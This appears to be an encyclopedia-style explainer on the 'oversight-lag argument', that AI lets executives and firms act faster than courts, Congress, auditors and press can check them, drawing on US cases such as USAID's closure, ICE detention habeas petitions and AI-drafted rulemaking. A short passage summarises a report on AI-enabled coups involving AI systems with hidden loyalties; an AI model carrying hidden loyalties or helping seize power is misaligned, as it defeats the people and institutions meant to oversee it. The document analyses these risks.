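# The oversight-lag argument: whether AI lets governments and firms outpace the institutions that check them

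## What does the argument claim?

The oversight-lag argument holds that governments and companies using frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time) will act, draft and litigate faster than legislatures, courts, auditors and journalists can examine what they do. The problem can arise without anyone breaking the law or hiding anything, because the checks remain in place but come after the event. Much of the writing on the subject concerns the American presidency, so it mostly discusses American institutions.

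Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, invented a scenario of this kind for his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). At 3:47 a.m., a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the power grid along the American east coast. An AI at US Cyber Command detects the intrusion within 30 milliseconds. Less than a second later, it has chosen a counterattack and found authority for it in permissions that officials gave in advance. Three minutes after the first probe, the other country's air defences are offline and its power grids are unstable. An officer gets a notification at 3:51. The president hears about it at 7:30, and the leaders of Congress find out from CNN later that day.

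Rozenshtein's scenario is invented, so it shows what he thinks is possible and is not evidence of what has happened. It is also odd as a story about presidential power, because the president is late too. A machine acting on old permissions acts faster than Congress can, but somebody could have examined those permissions beforehand, without time pressure.

### Overseers and the four delays

An overseer is a body whose job includes checking those who hold power. Often it checks the executive, the branch of government that carries out the law, from the head of government down to the agencies.

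Courts decide whether an action was lawful, and they can cancel it or order compensation. But judges have to wait for someone to sue, and then for evidence, motions and a trial, as Macey (2006) pointed out in *Executive Branch Usurpation of Power*. While a case is being decided, a judge can halt the action with a court order called interim relief. For example, after the Department of Defense designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, a federal judge in California granted the company a preliminary injunction, an American form of interim relief, in March 2026 (O'Keefe 2026, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*).

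Legislatures write laws, approve spending, and can summon and investigate officials. Macey doubts that control of spending is worth much in practice, because legislators who withhold funds lose the support of interest groups and the cooperation of agencies. Audit offices, such as Congress's Government Accountability Office, examine how agencies spend money and whether their programmes work. They publish their findings but generally cannot order anyone to stop. Many American agencies also have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress.

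The press has no formal powers. Journalists find things out, often because an insider has talked, and courts and legislatures then act on what they read. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib among the scandals that came to light only because employees or officers spoke up.

Oversight lag is the time between an action and the moment an overseer can stop, correct or punish it. It is the sum of four delays:

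*lag = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to make the decision effective*

Auditors and journalists mainly shorten the time it takes to notice and understand. Courts and legislatures still have to decide, and a ruling has no effect until the agency obeys it, which may not happen until after an appeal. In Rozenshtein's scenario, noticing alone takes Congress hours.

The argument depends on the length of the lag relative to the pace of action, which can grow even as the lag itself shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency needs ten days for each action and a court needs a hundred days to stop one. The agency completes ten actions in the time the court takes to decide a single case. If AI cuts the agency's time to two days and the court's to fifty, the court is twice as fast, but the agency now completes twenty-five actions per case. Evidence that courts have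 sped up would therefore not be enough to refute the argument.

### The premises

The argument has four premises, and different evidence would refute each.

1. **AI speeds up action.** Governments and firms that adopt AI finish consequential actions sooner, or finish more of them in the same time. This would be false if agencies and companies with AI turned out to issue rules, bring cases and run operations at much the same rate as before.
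2. **AI speeds up checking less.** The cost of checking, meaning the time, skill and information needed to judge whether an action is lawful, accurate and justified, falls more slowly than the cost of acting. Overseers whose four delays shrank in proportion to the time it takes to act would be the counterexample.
3. **Neither inertia nor friction cancels the difference.** Institutional inertia is the slowness with which organisations change how they work, whatever the technology allows. Bureaucratic friction is the delay, discretion, dissent and leaking that arise because orders pass through many people. The premise fails if either one holds the executive back enough to use up the speed that AI gives it over its overseers.
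4. **Late checks are weaker checks.** Some actions are completed before review, which is to say that their effects are hard to reverse by the time an overseer rules on them. Against this, one would have to show that overseers can usually repair the damage afterwards, or that the prospect of later punishment deters officials just as well.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and the argument may work for cyber operations but fail for pension decisions.

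The argument doesn't apply to checks made before an action, because they involve no lag. O'Keefe proposes something similar, in which the executive would need congressional approval before deploying advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. In the invented cyber operation, Congress would have examined the system and its standing permissions months earlier, but it still wouldn't know how the system would use those permissions on a given night.

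### Where the argument comes from

Lawyers who study technology have complained for decades that law changes more slowly than the technologies it governs, which they call the pacing problem. Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to write a rule and courts take years to decide a case, so some technologies end up under outdated rules and others under none. In 2008, for example, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to block its start-up because they thought it might destroy the Earth. The court refused to order a delay, and a ruling on the merits could have taken years.

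In the pacing problem, government as a whole is slow, but in the oversight-lag argument the executive is fast. That idea also predates today's AI. Macey made the argument in 2006 about the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which can bring an enforcement action at any time, while members of Congress must first agree among themselves. Macey thought the internet had shortened the time available to respond to events with new policy, and that this favoured whichever branch had the fewest constraints. The political theorist William Scheuerman argued more generally in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* that liberal constitutions rely on the executive to act quickly and on legislatures and courts to deliberate, so a faster society shifts power towards the executive. He returned to the theme in *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024).

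Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule went further in their book *The Executive Unbound*. According to the review *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, they argue that neither the law, Congress nor the courts meaningfully constrain the federal executive in practice. *A review of The Executive Unbound*, in the Claremont Review of Books, replied that Congress and the courts can greatly change what agencies do, and cited a case in which the Supreme Court told an agency that it had the power, and perhaps the duty, to regulate emissions. The oversight-lag argument holds only if this reply is at least partly right, because AI cannot weaken checks by making them late if they already do nothing.

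Writers on AI took up the theme in 2025. That May, the programmer Jordan Fisher published *Liberty by Design*. Its chapter *Rapid fire governance* argues that the executive will gain most from automation by default, because it already employs far more labour than the legislature. His remedy is an early form of equal access, the proposal that overseers get AI as capable as the AI used by those they oversee. Members of Congress would have AI as strong as the executive's and, in total, as much computing power. They would also have automated inspectors that read everything the executive's AI agents produce. Congress could also cut off payment for the executive's computing. Fisher wants it to be able to do this quickly because a month's delay might equal years of democratic subversion, but this is a guess about far more powerful systems, and he offers no calculation to support it.

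In an October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein describes five mechanisms by which AI could concentrate power in the presidency. AI-enabled attacks give presidents grounds to invoke emergency powers and keep them. Automated surveillance lets the government enforce every rule against every violator, where limited staff once forced it to choose. AI-written government messages, tailored to each reader, drown out other voices. In national security, classification hides AI systems that nobody can fully explain, a problem the law professor Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box". Finally, AI trained on a president's preferences could apply them throughout the bureaucracy. Speed matters most to emergency powers and national security, where Rozenshtein expects action to finish before Congress can respond. The other three mechanisms mainly concern reach and control, and would be a worry even if Congress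 and the courts kept up.

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jack Goldsmith, another law professor, responded that he was very sceptical that the US government had the competence to do any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed that enthusiasts forget the "sticky frictions" and that the change might take a long time. He then made a smaller claim, that an executive even 10 percent more powerful would be a very big deal to lawyers. That is easier to defend, but inertia could plausibly cancel out a 10 percent gain.

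The research agenda that O'Keefe and colleagues published in May 2026 comes closest to stating the lag argument. They write that AI lets a government make and carry out decisions at superhuman speed and scale, which may leave courts less able to step in with an injunction. Injured citizens would then have only after-the-fact remedies, which are harder to win, especially against the federal government, and may be inadequate. They also give reasons for the second premise. The executive can act as a unit, while Congress has trouble identifying and asserting its collective interests, and the executive has more tasks to which it can apply AI. They acknowledge, however, that government adoption of software is slow and clumsy, and they expect it to trail the private sector for some time.

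It is harder to say how much weaker late remedies are. Rozenshtein himself closes with two checks that came late but still worked: the limits on surveillance that followed the Senate's Church Committee inquiry in the 1970s, and the Supreme Court's rulings on detention after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both constrained what presidents could do next, but they did less for people the government had already spied on or held for years.

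Forethought, a research organisation, gives the best reason to doubt the second premise, though it accepts most of the worry. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* grants that the speed of AI will make it harder for human overseers to keep up, but argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and leave records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. Overseers will benefit from this only if they have access to the records and the law requires governments to log their use of AI comprehensively, as Forethought also proposes.

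### Governments and firms

The argument makes the same claim about firms, except that their overseers are courts and regulators. Most regulators belong to the executive, so an agency that adopts AI may become quicker at checking companies and also harder for Congress to check. Forethought thinks company leaders, like heads of government, have needed large human bureaucracies that limit any one person's influence, and that AI could remove this limit too. Forethought still treats government as the special case because of its size and its monopoly on the legitimate use of violence.

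Late checks probably work better against firms than against governments, because a court can make a company pay damages years after the event and most of the obstacles to suing the federal government do not apply. Brookings' *As technology races forward* (2024) argues, however, that two Supreme Court rulings leave front-line decisions about AI to the companies that build it. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency regulates a question of vast importance, and *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the courts' deference to agencies' readings of vague statutes. This complaint is mostly about authority, since faster tools would not help an agency that lacks the power to regulate. The rulings add to lag only where an agency has that power but must now spend longer defending its regulations in court.

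### Capture, secrecy and coups

Oversight can also fail because an overseer does not want to act. People easily confuse this with lag, but better software does not fix it. An overseer may be captured, meaning that it has come to serve those it is supposed to check, a risk that Rozenshtein raises about inspectors general. A captured inspector may still deliver every report on time. A legislature may also see an abuse promptly and let it pass out of party loyalty. O'Keefe and colleagues count Congress's frequent acquiescence to presidents among the long-term trends that worry them.

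Secrecy is closer to lag, since an overseer who never learns of an action is, in effect, endlessly late in noticing it. But the remedy is different, because a court or committee that cannot see classified records must get access to them before working faster would help. AI alone could make secrecy worse. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that, by default, government AI systems will not leak or blow the whistle, which would tempt officials to give them the most controversial work.

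A coup removes the overseers or makes them irrelevant. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three things that would make one easier: AI workforces loyal only to a leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access for a few people to capabilities such as cyber offence. The report covers company leaders as well as heads of state, and it assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Rozenshtein's argument assumes only the systems of 2025 and the next few years. Both arguments are concerned with the people who carry out orders. Forethought notes that some South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024 and thinks they probably prevented something worse. They refused before the orders could take effect, whereas a court ruling would have come later.

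## How slow are checks on power without AI?

American judges can halt a government action within days, but they usually need months or years to decide whether it was lawful. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an order denying citizenship to children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. Three days later a judge in Seattle blocked it with a temporary restraining order, which lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. On 5 February a judge in Maryland issued a longer-lasting preliminary injunction.

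Official statistics exist for the slower stages. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* covers trial courts in the year to June 2026, and its *Median Time Intervals in Months for Cases Terminated on the Merits* covers appeals in the year to September 2025.

| Stage | Median time |
|---|---|
| Civil case, from filing to closure | 6.9 months (Washington, D.C.: 7.1) |
| Civil case, from filing to trial | 33.7 months (Washington, D.C.: 66.4) |
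| Appeal, from notice of appeal to decision | 9.9 months |
| Whole route, from filing in the lower court to decision on appeal | 33.9 months |

The 6.9-month median understates how long contested cases take, because it covers every civil case, including those that settle or fail early. The previous year's median of 22.5 months was probably too high, because courts closed about 190,000 more cases that year than the year before, and many of them must have been old. According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*, the median appeal in the year to June 2026 took 5.8 months in the fastest circuit and 15.9 in the slowest. Few cases go on to the Supreme Court, which decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026).

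Other overseers are harder to time. Congress can pass a statute in a day once it wants to, but reaching that point can take months. In July 2025, two members of the House introduced a bill to make the Justice Department release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. House leaders would not schedule a vote, so supporters had to collect 218 signatures to force one, which took until November. Both chambers then approved the bill on the same day. A year later, Democrats still complained that the department had withheld or wrongly redacted many of the records, according to KJZZ's *Back in the majority* (2026).

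Auditors usually take months. In September 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the federal disaster agency had broken the law by not spending money Congress had approved that year. Journalists and citizens who request records under the Freedom of Information Act should get an answer within 20 working days, but at the end of the 2024 fiscal year agencies had more than 260,000 overdue requests.

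### Actions completed before review

Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, according to the Federal Register, more than in his entire first term. Whether judges could stop an order in time depended a good deal on when it took effect. The citizenship order covered only children born at least 30 days after he signed it, so judges blocked it before it applied to anyone.

The closure of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, came without such a delay:

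- On 20 January 2025, Trump paused foreign aid. Within days, officials told aid organisations to stop work.
- On 7 February, a judge in Washington temporarily stopped the agency from putting about 2,200 employees on leave. He lifted the order two weeks later.
- On 10 March, the secretary of state announced that he had cancelled 83 percent of the agency's programmes.
- On 18 March, 57 days after the pause, a judge in Maryland ruled that the dismantling of the agency had probably violated the Constitution.
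- On 28 March, an appeals court suspended that ruling.
- On 1 July, the State Department took over what was left.

The Maryland judge could order officials to restore employees' email accounts, but he did not revive the cancelled programmes, and by then aid organisations had dismissed staff and closed clinics. The courts were very fast by the usual standards of litigation, with the first order coming after 18 days. USAID is therefore a good example of how checks can weaken when they come late, even without AI. Delay was only part of the reason the courts did not protect the agency, however, because other judges lifted or suspended two of the orders that would have done so.

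In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA*, which grew out of the citizenship order, that a single trial judge probably lacks the power to block a policy for the whole country. Judges had issued about 25 of these nationwide injunctions in the first 100 days of Trump's second term, according to the Court's opinion. When a judge blocks a policy while a case is pending, the order may now protect only the people who sued. Lawyers can still bring a class action on behalf of everyone affected, but they have to persuade a judge that the group qualifies. In their Lawfare agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues cite the growing difficulty of getting preliminary injunctions as one reason to doubt that American institutions are ready for a government that uses AI.

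*CASA* increases the number of rulings people need, not the time each one takes, because the government can keep applying a policy to everyone who has not yet sued.

### One memo and tens of thousands of cases

Immigration detention is one example. Most immigrants without criminal records whom agents arrested away from the border could once ask an immigration judge for release on bond. On 8 July 2025, the head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ended this for many of them in a memo, according to Mint's *Trump Administration's ICE detention crackdown puts US courts under severe strain*. These detainees could then get out only by filing a habeas corpus petition, which asks a federal judge to make the government justify holding someone.

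Detained immigrants filed 105 habeas petitions in March 2025 and 9,059 in March 2026 (TRAC, *Surge in Immigration Lawsuits Hits Record High in 2026*, 2026). *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026) counts 83,328 cases between January 2025 and 29 September 2026, although new cases began to slow in April. These numbers probably understate how many people had grounds to sue. A Michigan lawyer quoted in *Habeas Cases Flood Courts After Immigrant Detention Shift* (Karp, 2026) said that only detainees who could find and pay a qualified lawyer were filing.

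The courts often handled the habeas cases quickly, and lawyers told Karp that they were pleasantly surprised. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Detention Cases Weigh on Courts, Months After Spike* (2026) reports that chief judges trained staff attorneys to work only on these cases, borrowed judges from other courts and hired more clerks. Other cases were delayed as a result. In Minnesota, Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz said that civil rights, business and contract cases had suffered most, and a chief judge in Florida warned that one of her courthouses might have to stop hearing civil cases.

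The government's own lawyers had more trouble. Polantz (2026) reported in *Trump's immigration approach is gumming up the courts* that the US attorney for West Texas had moved both civil and criminal lawyers to full-time habeas work. One immigration lawyer complained that Congress had given ICE money for its operations but had given the Justice Department none to defend them. The administration disputed all this. The Department of Homeland Security said it was "more than prepared" for the caseload, and the Justice Department blamed "rogue judges" (The Independent, *Trump's immigration crackdown is straining federal courts. Judges are raising the alarm*).

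The executive had little reason to slow down when its lawyers could not keep up in court. A detainee normally stays in jail until a judge rules, so delay harms the detainee far more than it harms ICE. An agency can therefore be badly overstretched in court and still carry on with the action that people are suing over, which weakens the claim that inertia will hold the executive back.

A ruling did not always end the matter. Many judges in Michigan gave the government a few working days to release a detainee or hold a bond hearing, and Michigan Public (2026) found that winning a case did not guarantee freedom. In January 2026, Schiltz listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases. Some detainees never got a ruling. NHPR's *Increasing habeas corpus petitions pose challenges for immigrant detainees, lawyers and courts* (2026) describes Cristofer Ortega-Varela, a 21-year-old from Honduras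 who spent about a year in a New Hampshire jail. The government deported him in April 2026 without a bond hearing, and the court then dismissed his petition because there was nothing left to decide. Even if he had won, he might have received only a bond hearing, because he already had a deportation order from childhood.

*CASA* seems to be only part of the reason for the flood, though several lawyers blame it and one told Karp that it was the only reason. Detainees have to file habeas petitions where the government is holding them, which would scatter the cases even without *CASA*. Lawyers also found a way around *CASA* in November 2025, when a California judge certified a nationwide class and ruled that its members were entitled to bond hearings. In January she wrote that immigration judges still appeared to be relying on the interpretation she had found unlawful. They might have responded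 to a nationwide injunction in the same way.

Higher courts took much longer. By October 2026, trial judges had ruled against detention without bond more than 21,150 times in a year, according to The New Republic's *Federal Court Hands Trump Major Win on Detaining People Indefinitely*. The Supreme Court did not agree to review the policy until 1 October, nearly fifteen months after the memo, according to Associated Press' *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants* (2026). The government may still win. On 23 October the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for it ten to seven, according to Hindustan Times' *US court backs ICE power to hold immigrants without bond* (2026).

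A short memo that didn't take AI to write produced tens of thousands of separate cases. Acting already took far less work than checking. AI could widen that gap, but anyone who measures it in 2027 or 2028 will have to subtract the gap that existed without AI to isolate AI's effect.

### Slow, powerless or unwilling

Caseload does not explain which courts were slow. *These Judges Take Months to Decide If Immigrants Have Been Unlawfully Detained* (Astudillo, 2026) found that courts in Minnesota often ruled in under two weeks, while judges in parts of Mississippi and Louisiana usually took three months or more. Yet Mississippi had fewer petitions than Minnesota, 967 compared with 1,730, according to a later update of the same ProPublica tracker. News From The States reported that nearly all the Mississippi petitions were still open more than six months after they began to arrive, and a critic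 there objected to judges waiting for a higher court to settle the question. If judges have decided to wait, better software will not make them rule sooner.

Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, argues in Persuasion's *Unbalanced Powers* that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can move at something close to Trump's speed. In 2025 it issued a series of reports on money that the administration had refused to spend. But the GAO cannot make an agency spend money, and in March 2026 the White House budget director told agencies that the GAO's views did not bind them. Groups have used the GAO's findings as evidence in court, though Kettl notes that none had yet won a case over the unspent money. The office could also sue, but its former head called that a last resort, and it has had only an acting head since he left in December 2025.

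Congress has plenty of authority, but in 2025 and 2026 it lacked a majority that wanted to use it against the president. In *Congressional Investigations* (2024), the law firm Akin predicted that, with Republicans about to control the White House and both chambers, committees would mainly investigate targets outside the federal government.

The pattern is older than Trump's second term. Democrats planned to investigate Trump when they won the House in 2018, as CBS News' *House Democrats prepare to take the reins* reported. Republicans planned to investigate President Biden when they were about to win it in 2022, according to The Hill's *What the House GOP plans to investigate in majority*. Congress's interest in oversight changed with its majority, while its speed stayed the same.

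The same thing happened in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers. They plan to investigate the Trump family's business dealings and suspected abuses by immigration agents, among other things, according to Los Angeles Times' *'Lawyer up'* (2026). But they have to wait, because Republicans keep control until the new Congress meets in January 2027 (Hindustan Times, *Arizona Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari threatens Trump with subpoenas as Democrats sweep midterms*, 2026). By then Trump will have governed for almost two years with his own party controlling Congress. Democrats also cannot easily legislate, since Trump has promised to veto bills he dislikes and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

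Partisanship therefore best explains why Congress investigated the administration so little in these two years. But even when a committee wants to investigate, the process can take years. In April 2019, House Democrats asked for Trump's tax returns. The Treasury refused, and after a court battle the committee received them in November 2022, when Trump had been out of office for almost two years. If the new committees meet the same resistance, 2027 will be a better test of legislative speed than 2025 or 2026.

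### A parliamentary comparison

In a parliamentary system the government usually commands a majority in the legislature, so party loyalty weakens legislative checks. But when the government loses that majority, the legislature can act against it without facing a presidential veto. In September 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, had lost his majority and was prepared to leave the European Union without an agreement. Members of Parliament took control of the parliamentary timetable and, against the government's wishes, passed a bill requiring him to ask for a delay. The bill went through the House of Commons in one day and became law five days later.

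The British courts were quick too. On 28 August 2019 the Queen, on Johnson's advice, approved a five-week suspension of Parliament. The Supreme Court ruled it unlawful on 24 September, 27 days after the approval and two weeks into the suspension, and members returned the next day. The case was unusually easy to decide quickly because it depended on a legal question with few disputed facts. The remedy was also easy because, although Parliament had lost two weeks, its members and staff were all still there, whereas USAID no longer had all its staff when the judge in Maryland ruled.

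## Is AI making governments act faster?

Governments have announced many plans to work faster with AI, and they already use it for thousands of tasks, but hardly anyone has measured whether they finish anything sooner. The argument's first premise, that AI speeds up action, can't be established without such measurements, because plans show only what officials hope for and using AI doesn't necessarily make an agency faster. A tool may save time on one step while the other steps take as long as before, or it may make up for staff who have left, so the agency works at its old pace with fewer people.

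American officials have made their biggest promises about AI in rulemaking, the process by which an agency issues binding regulations. An agency normally publishes a proposal, collects public comments, answers the important ones and publishes a final rule with its reasons. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes a recent change to the national limit on fine particles in the air. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page introduction to the rule. AI could plausibly do much of that reading and writing.

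### The Department of Transportation

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use its own version of Google's Gemini to write regulations. The department's rules include safety requirements for aircraft and gas pipelines. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. He wanted the department to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations.

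According to notes of the meeting, Zerzan said the department didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, and added, "We're flooding the zone." The phrase usually means producing more than opponents can respond to, which is close to what the oversight-lag argument predicts.

The department had shown the technology to more than 100 employees in December. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing a regulation, and staff would do the rest. He asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing that opens the process. But one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part of a rule that has legal force.

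Even producing a complete draft in 20 minutes would shorten only the start of the process. The 30-day target covers only the steps before White House review, which is followed by public comment and the final rule.

The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 attorneys. It therefore has fewer people to check what Gemini writes, and some of the time AI saves may only make up for the loss of staff. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

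One employee told ProPublica that the U.S. Department of Transportation had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished in January. The department does not appear to have identified that rule, or any other it has published since, as drafted by AI. It has mostly issued strategies and policies. *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, part of the department's AI strategy for 2026 and 2027, presents AI-assisted rulemaking as a way to give innovators a faster path to market.

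In July 2026, Deputy Transportation Secretary Steven Bradbury said that his department was using AI to speed up its rulemaking, according to Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026). His example was digesting the tens of thousands of comments that complicated rules attract, rather than drafting the rules. He gave no figure for the time saved.

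In an AI policy dated 26 August, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a qualified employee to review and validate any AI results used in a final document. If staff review the results carefully, this will take up some of the time that AI saves. The department also automatically deletes prompts and outputs after seven days, except official records, which employees must save elsewhere. If a journalist requested the rest, they could easily be deleted before the department's 20-working-day deadline to answer. Forethought wants governments to keep such records. The policy may not be in force yet, since the published copy gives its effective date as "July XX".

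### DOGE's plan to halve federal regulation

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, reportedly planned to use AI to help remove half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The Guardian's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create 'delete list' of federal regulations* (2025) describes leaked documents in which DOGE proposed that AI review 200,000 federal regulations and select those the law no longer required. According to the leaked slides, AI would also write the paperwork for each repeal, and attorneys would edit it.

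Accounts differ on how far agencies used the tools. The best-known tool, SweetREX, is named after its creator, Christopher Sweet, an economics undergraduate. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, reports that DOGE used SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations. DOGE also reportedly used it to write every deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Housing staff who disagreed with a recommendation had to explain why in writing, so agreeing was quicker. But Public Citizen, an advocacy group that also opposes such uses of AI, says it is unclear whether DOGE used SweetREX at all, and the housing department has not commented. Democracy Forward, a legal group, has sued the housing department and three other agencies for records that might settle the question.

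DOGE almost certainly missed its target of removing half of 200,000 regulations. *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, the government's tally, counts 646 deregulatory actions that year, of which 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations. To meet the target, those 218 actions would have had to eliminate about 460 regulations each, on average. The fiscal year ended in September, almost four months before DOGE's deadline, but the later months do not seem to have made up the difference. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* reported in March 2026 that the administration had erased only a handful of big-ticket rules.

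These totals don't show how many of the 646 actions involved AI. An administration that had made deregulation a priority would have repealed many rules without AI, so even a record year would not have proved that AI sped up the work.

### What the federal inventory counts

The best overview of AI tools in use is the inventory that federal agencies compile for the White House Office of Management and Budget. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses. The figures below for earlier years are calculated from percentages in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

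| Year | Reported uses | Uses flagged as higher-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 700 | no comparable figure |
| 2024 | about 2,100 | 351 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 445 |

Some of this growth comes from better reporting. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in what the agency reports, not to any major change in what it does. Without NASA, the total would still have risen by about 1,000. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a steeper rise of 105 percent, from 1,757 uses in 2024, probably because it started from an earlier version of that year's list.

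The inventory also includes tools that agencies have not started to use or have abandoned. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). But the inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, whose national security uses matter most to Rozenshtein's version of the argument. Brookings notes that it also does not account for what DOGE did.

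The higher-risk figures are not directly comparable because the Trump administration uses a narrower test than the Biden administration did. The Biden administration counted systems that controlled or significantly influenced decisions affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration counts "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the principal basis for a decision. Agencies used the new test to downgrade 32 of the uses they had flagged in 2024, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The total still rose, so the real growth may be larger than the table shows. But nearly half of the 445 high-impact uses belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs, and they include summaries of clinical data and an automated voice for its call centres. If AI makes that work faster, it benefits veterans without making it harder for courts or legislatures to keep up.

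Chatbots have spread quickly too. More than three quarters of the largest agencies told the budget office that they had given one to at least 10,000 employees. The Department of Transportation's chatbot reached more than 5,000 users, with an average of 900 active at once each day, according to the U.S. DOT Volpe Center. These numbers show that officials use AI, but they don't measure how much earlier officials finish their work.

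Several AI tools could directly affect how fast an agency can act. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) says the Treasury reported a tool that finds regulations to repeal and drafts the documents. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation has a similar tool. Sorting comments by hand can take months on a controversial rule, so AI could save a lot of time. That saving will disappear if officials have to reread the comments to check the AI's summary, or if a court strikes down the rule because officials missed an important comment.

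Two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, come closest to what the lag argument describes. They search for grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. The tools presumably let officials find grants to consider cancelling much sooner than if they had to read each one, but organisations that lose money still have to go to court at the usual pace. FedScoop reported both tools but does not say how many grants they flagged or what happened to those grants.

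### Re-scoring five years of audits

On 21 May 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services announced its Audit Enforcement and Risk Oversight initiative (AERO). Organisations that spend large amounts of federal money must be audited each year. AERO uses AI to re-score at least five years of these audits for every organisation that receives $1 million or more a year, according to an article in the National Law Review. The department can then withhold payments, end grants or bar an organisation from future funding.

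AI speeds up the search for targets here by scanning the results of completed audits for patterns that officials missed or did not pursue. The department announced AERO in a press release and letters to state governors and treasurers, without asking for public comment, and has not publicly explained how the scoring works. A hospital that passed its audits under the old standards could therefore face questions about them under new ones.

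AERO is an awkward example for the lag argument because here the executive is the overseer. The audits exist to protect public money, and the department says that hundreds of grant recipients have failed to file theirs, with some more than two years late. Congress presumably wanted a faster check on them when it required the audits. But AERO is also a government action that can cut off a hospital's money, and the hospital would need a court to stop it.

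It is unknown how many organisations will end up in court. The article advises hospitals that might sue, so it focuses on the dangers. It describes what the department may do rather than penalties it has already imposed. Some of the work hardly needs AI, since a simple list would show who has not filed an audit.

### Virginia, the United Arab Emirates and Britain

In July 2025, the governor of Virginia, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use an AI tool from the start-up Vulcan Technologies to find regulations they could shorten or remove. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that he wanted to cut regulations by one third. Vulcan's chief executive disputed parts of her article in a comment below it, but not the part about Virginia. Youngkin's office said at the time that the state had already cut more than a quarter of its regulatory requirements,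 so agencies had done most of the cutting before the order. Virginia therefore shows how much a determined government can cut without AI, but not clearly how much the tool added.

In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to help write and revise laws with AI. The system is supposed to track the effects of laws and suggest changes. Before it was running, the government forecast that it would make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. That forecast would be hard to apply elsewhere, because the country's parliament is mainly advisory. Where a legislature can reject or amend a bill, drafting is a smaller part of the time it takes to pass a law.

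The British government's AI team built a tool called Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes. In 2025, the government tried it on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and said its results were nearly identical to those of officials who did the same work. The government later reported that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, not counting the time officials spent on checks. The comparison with officials makes this better evidence than most, although the government was testing its own product. Sorting responses is also just one step of policymaking, and ministers still have to decide what to do about them.

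### Who measured the gains

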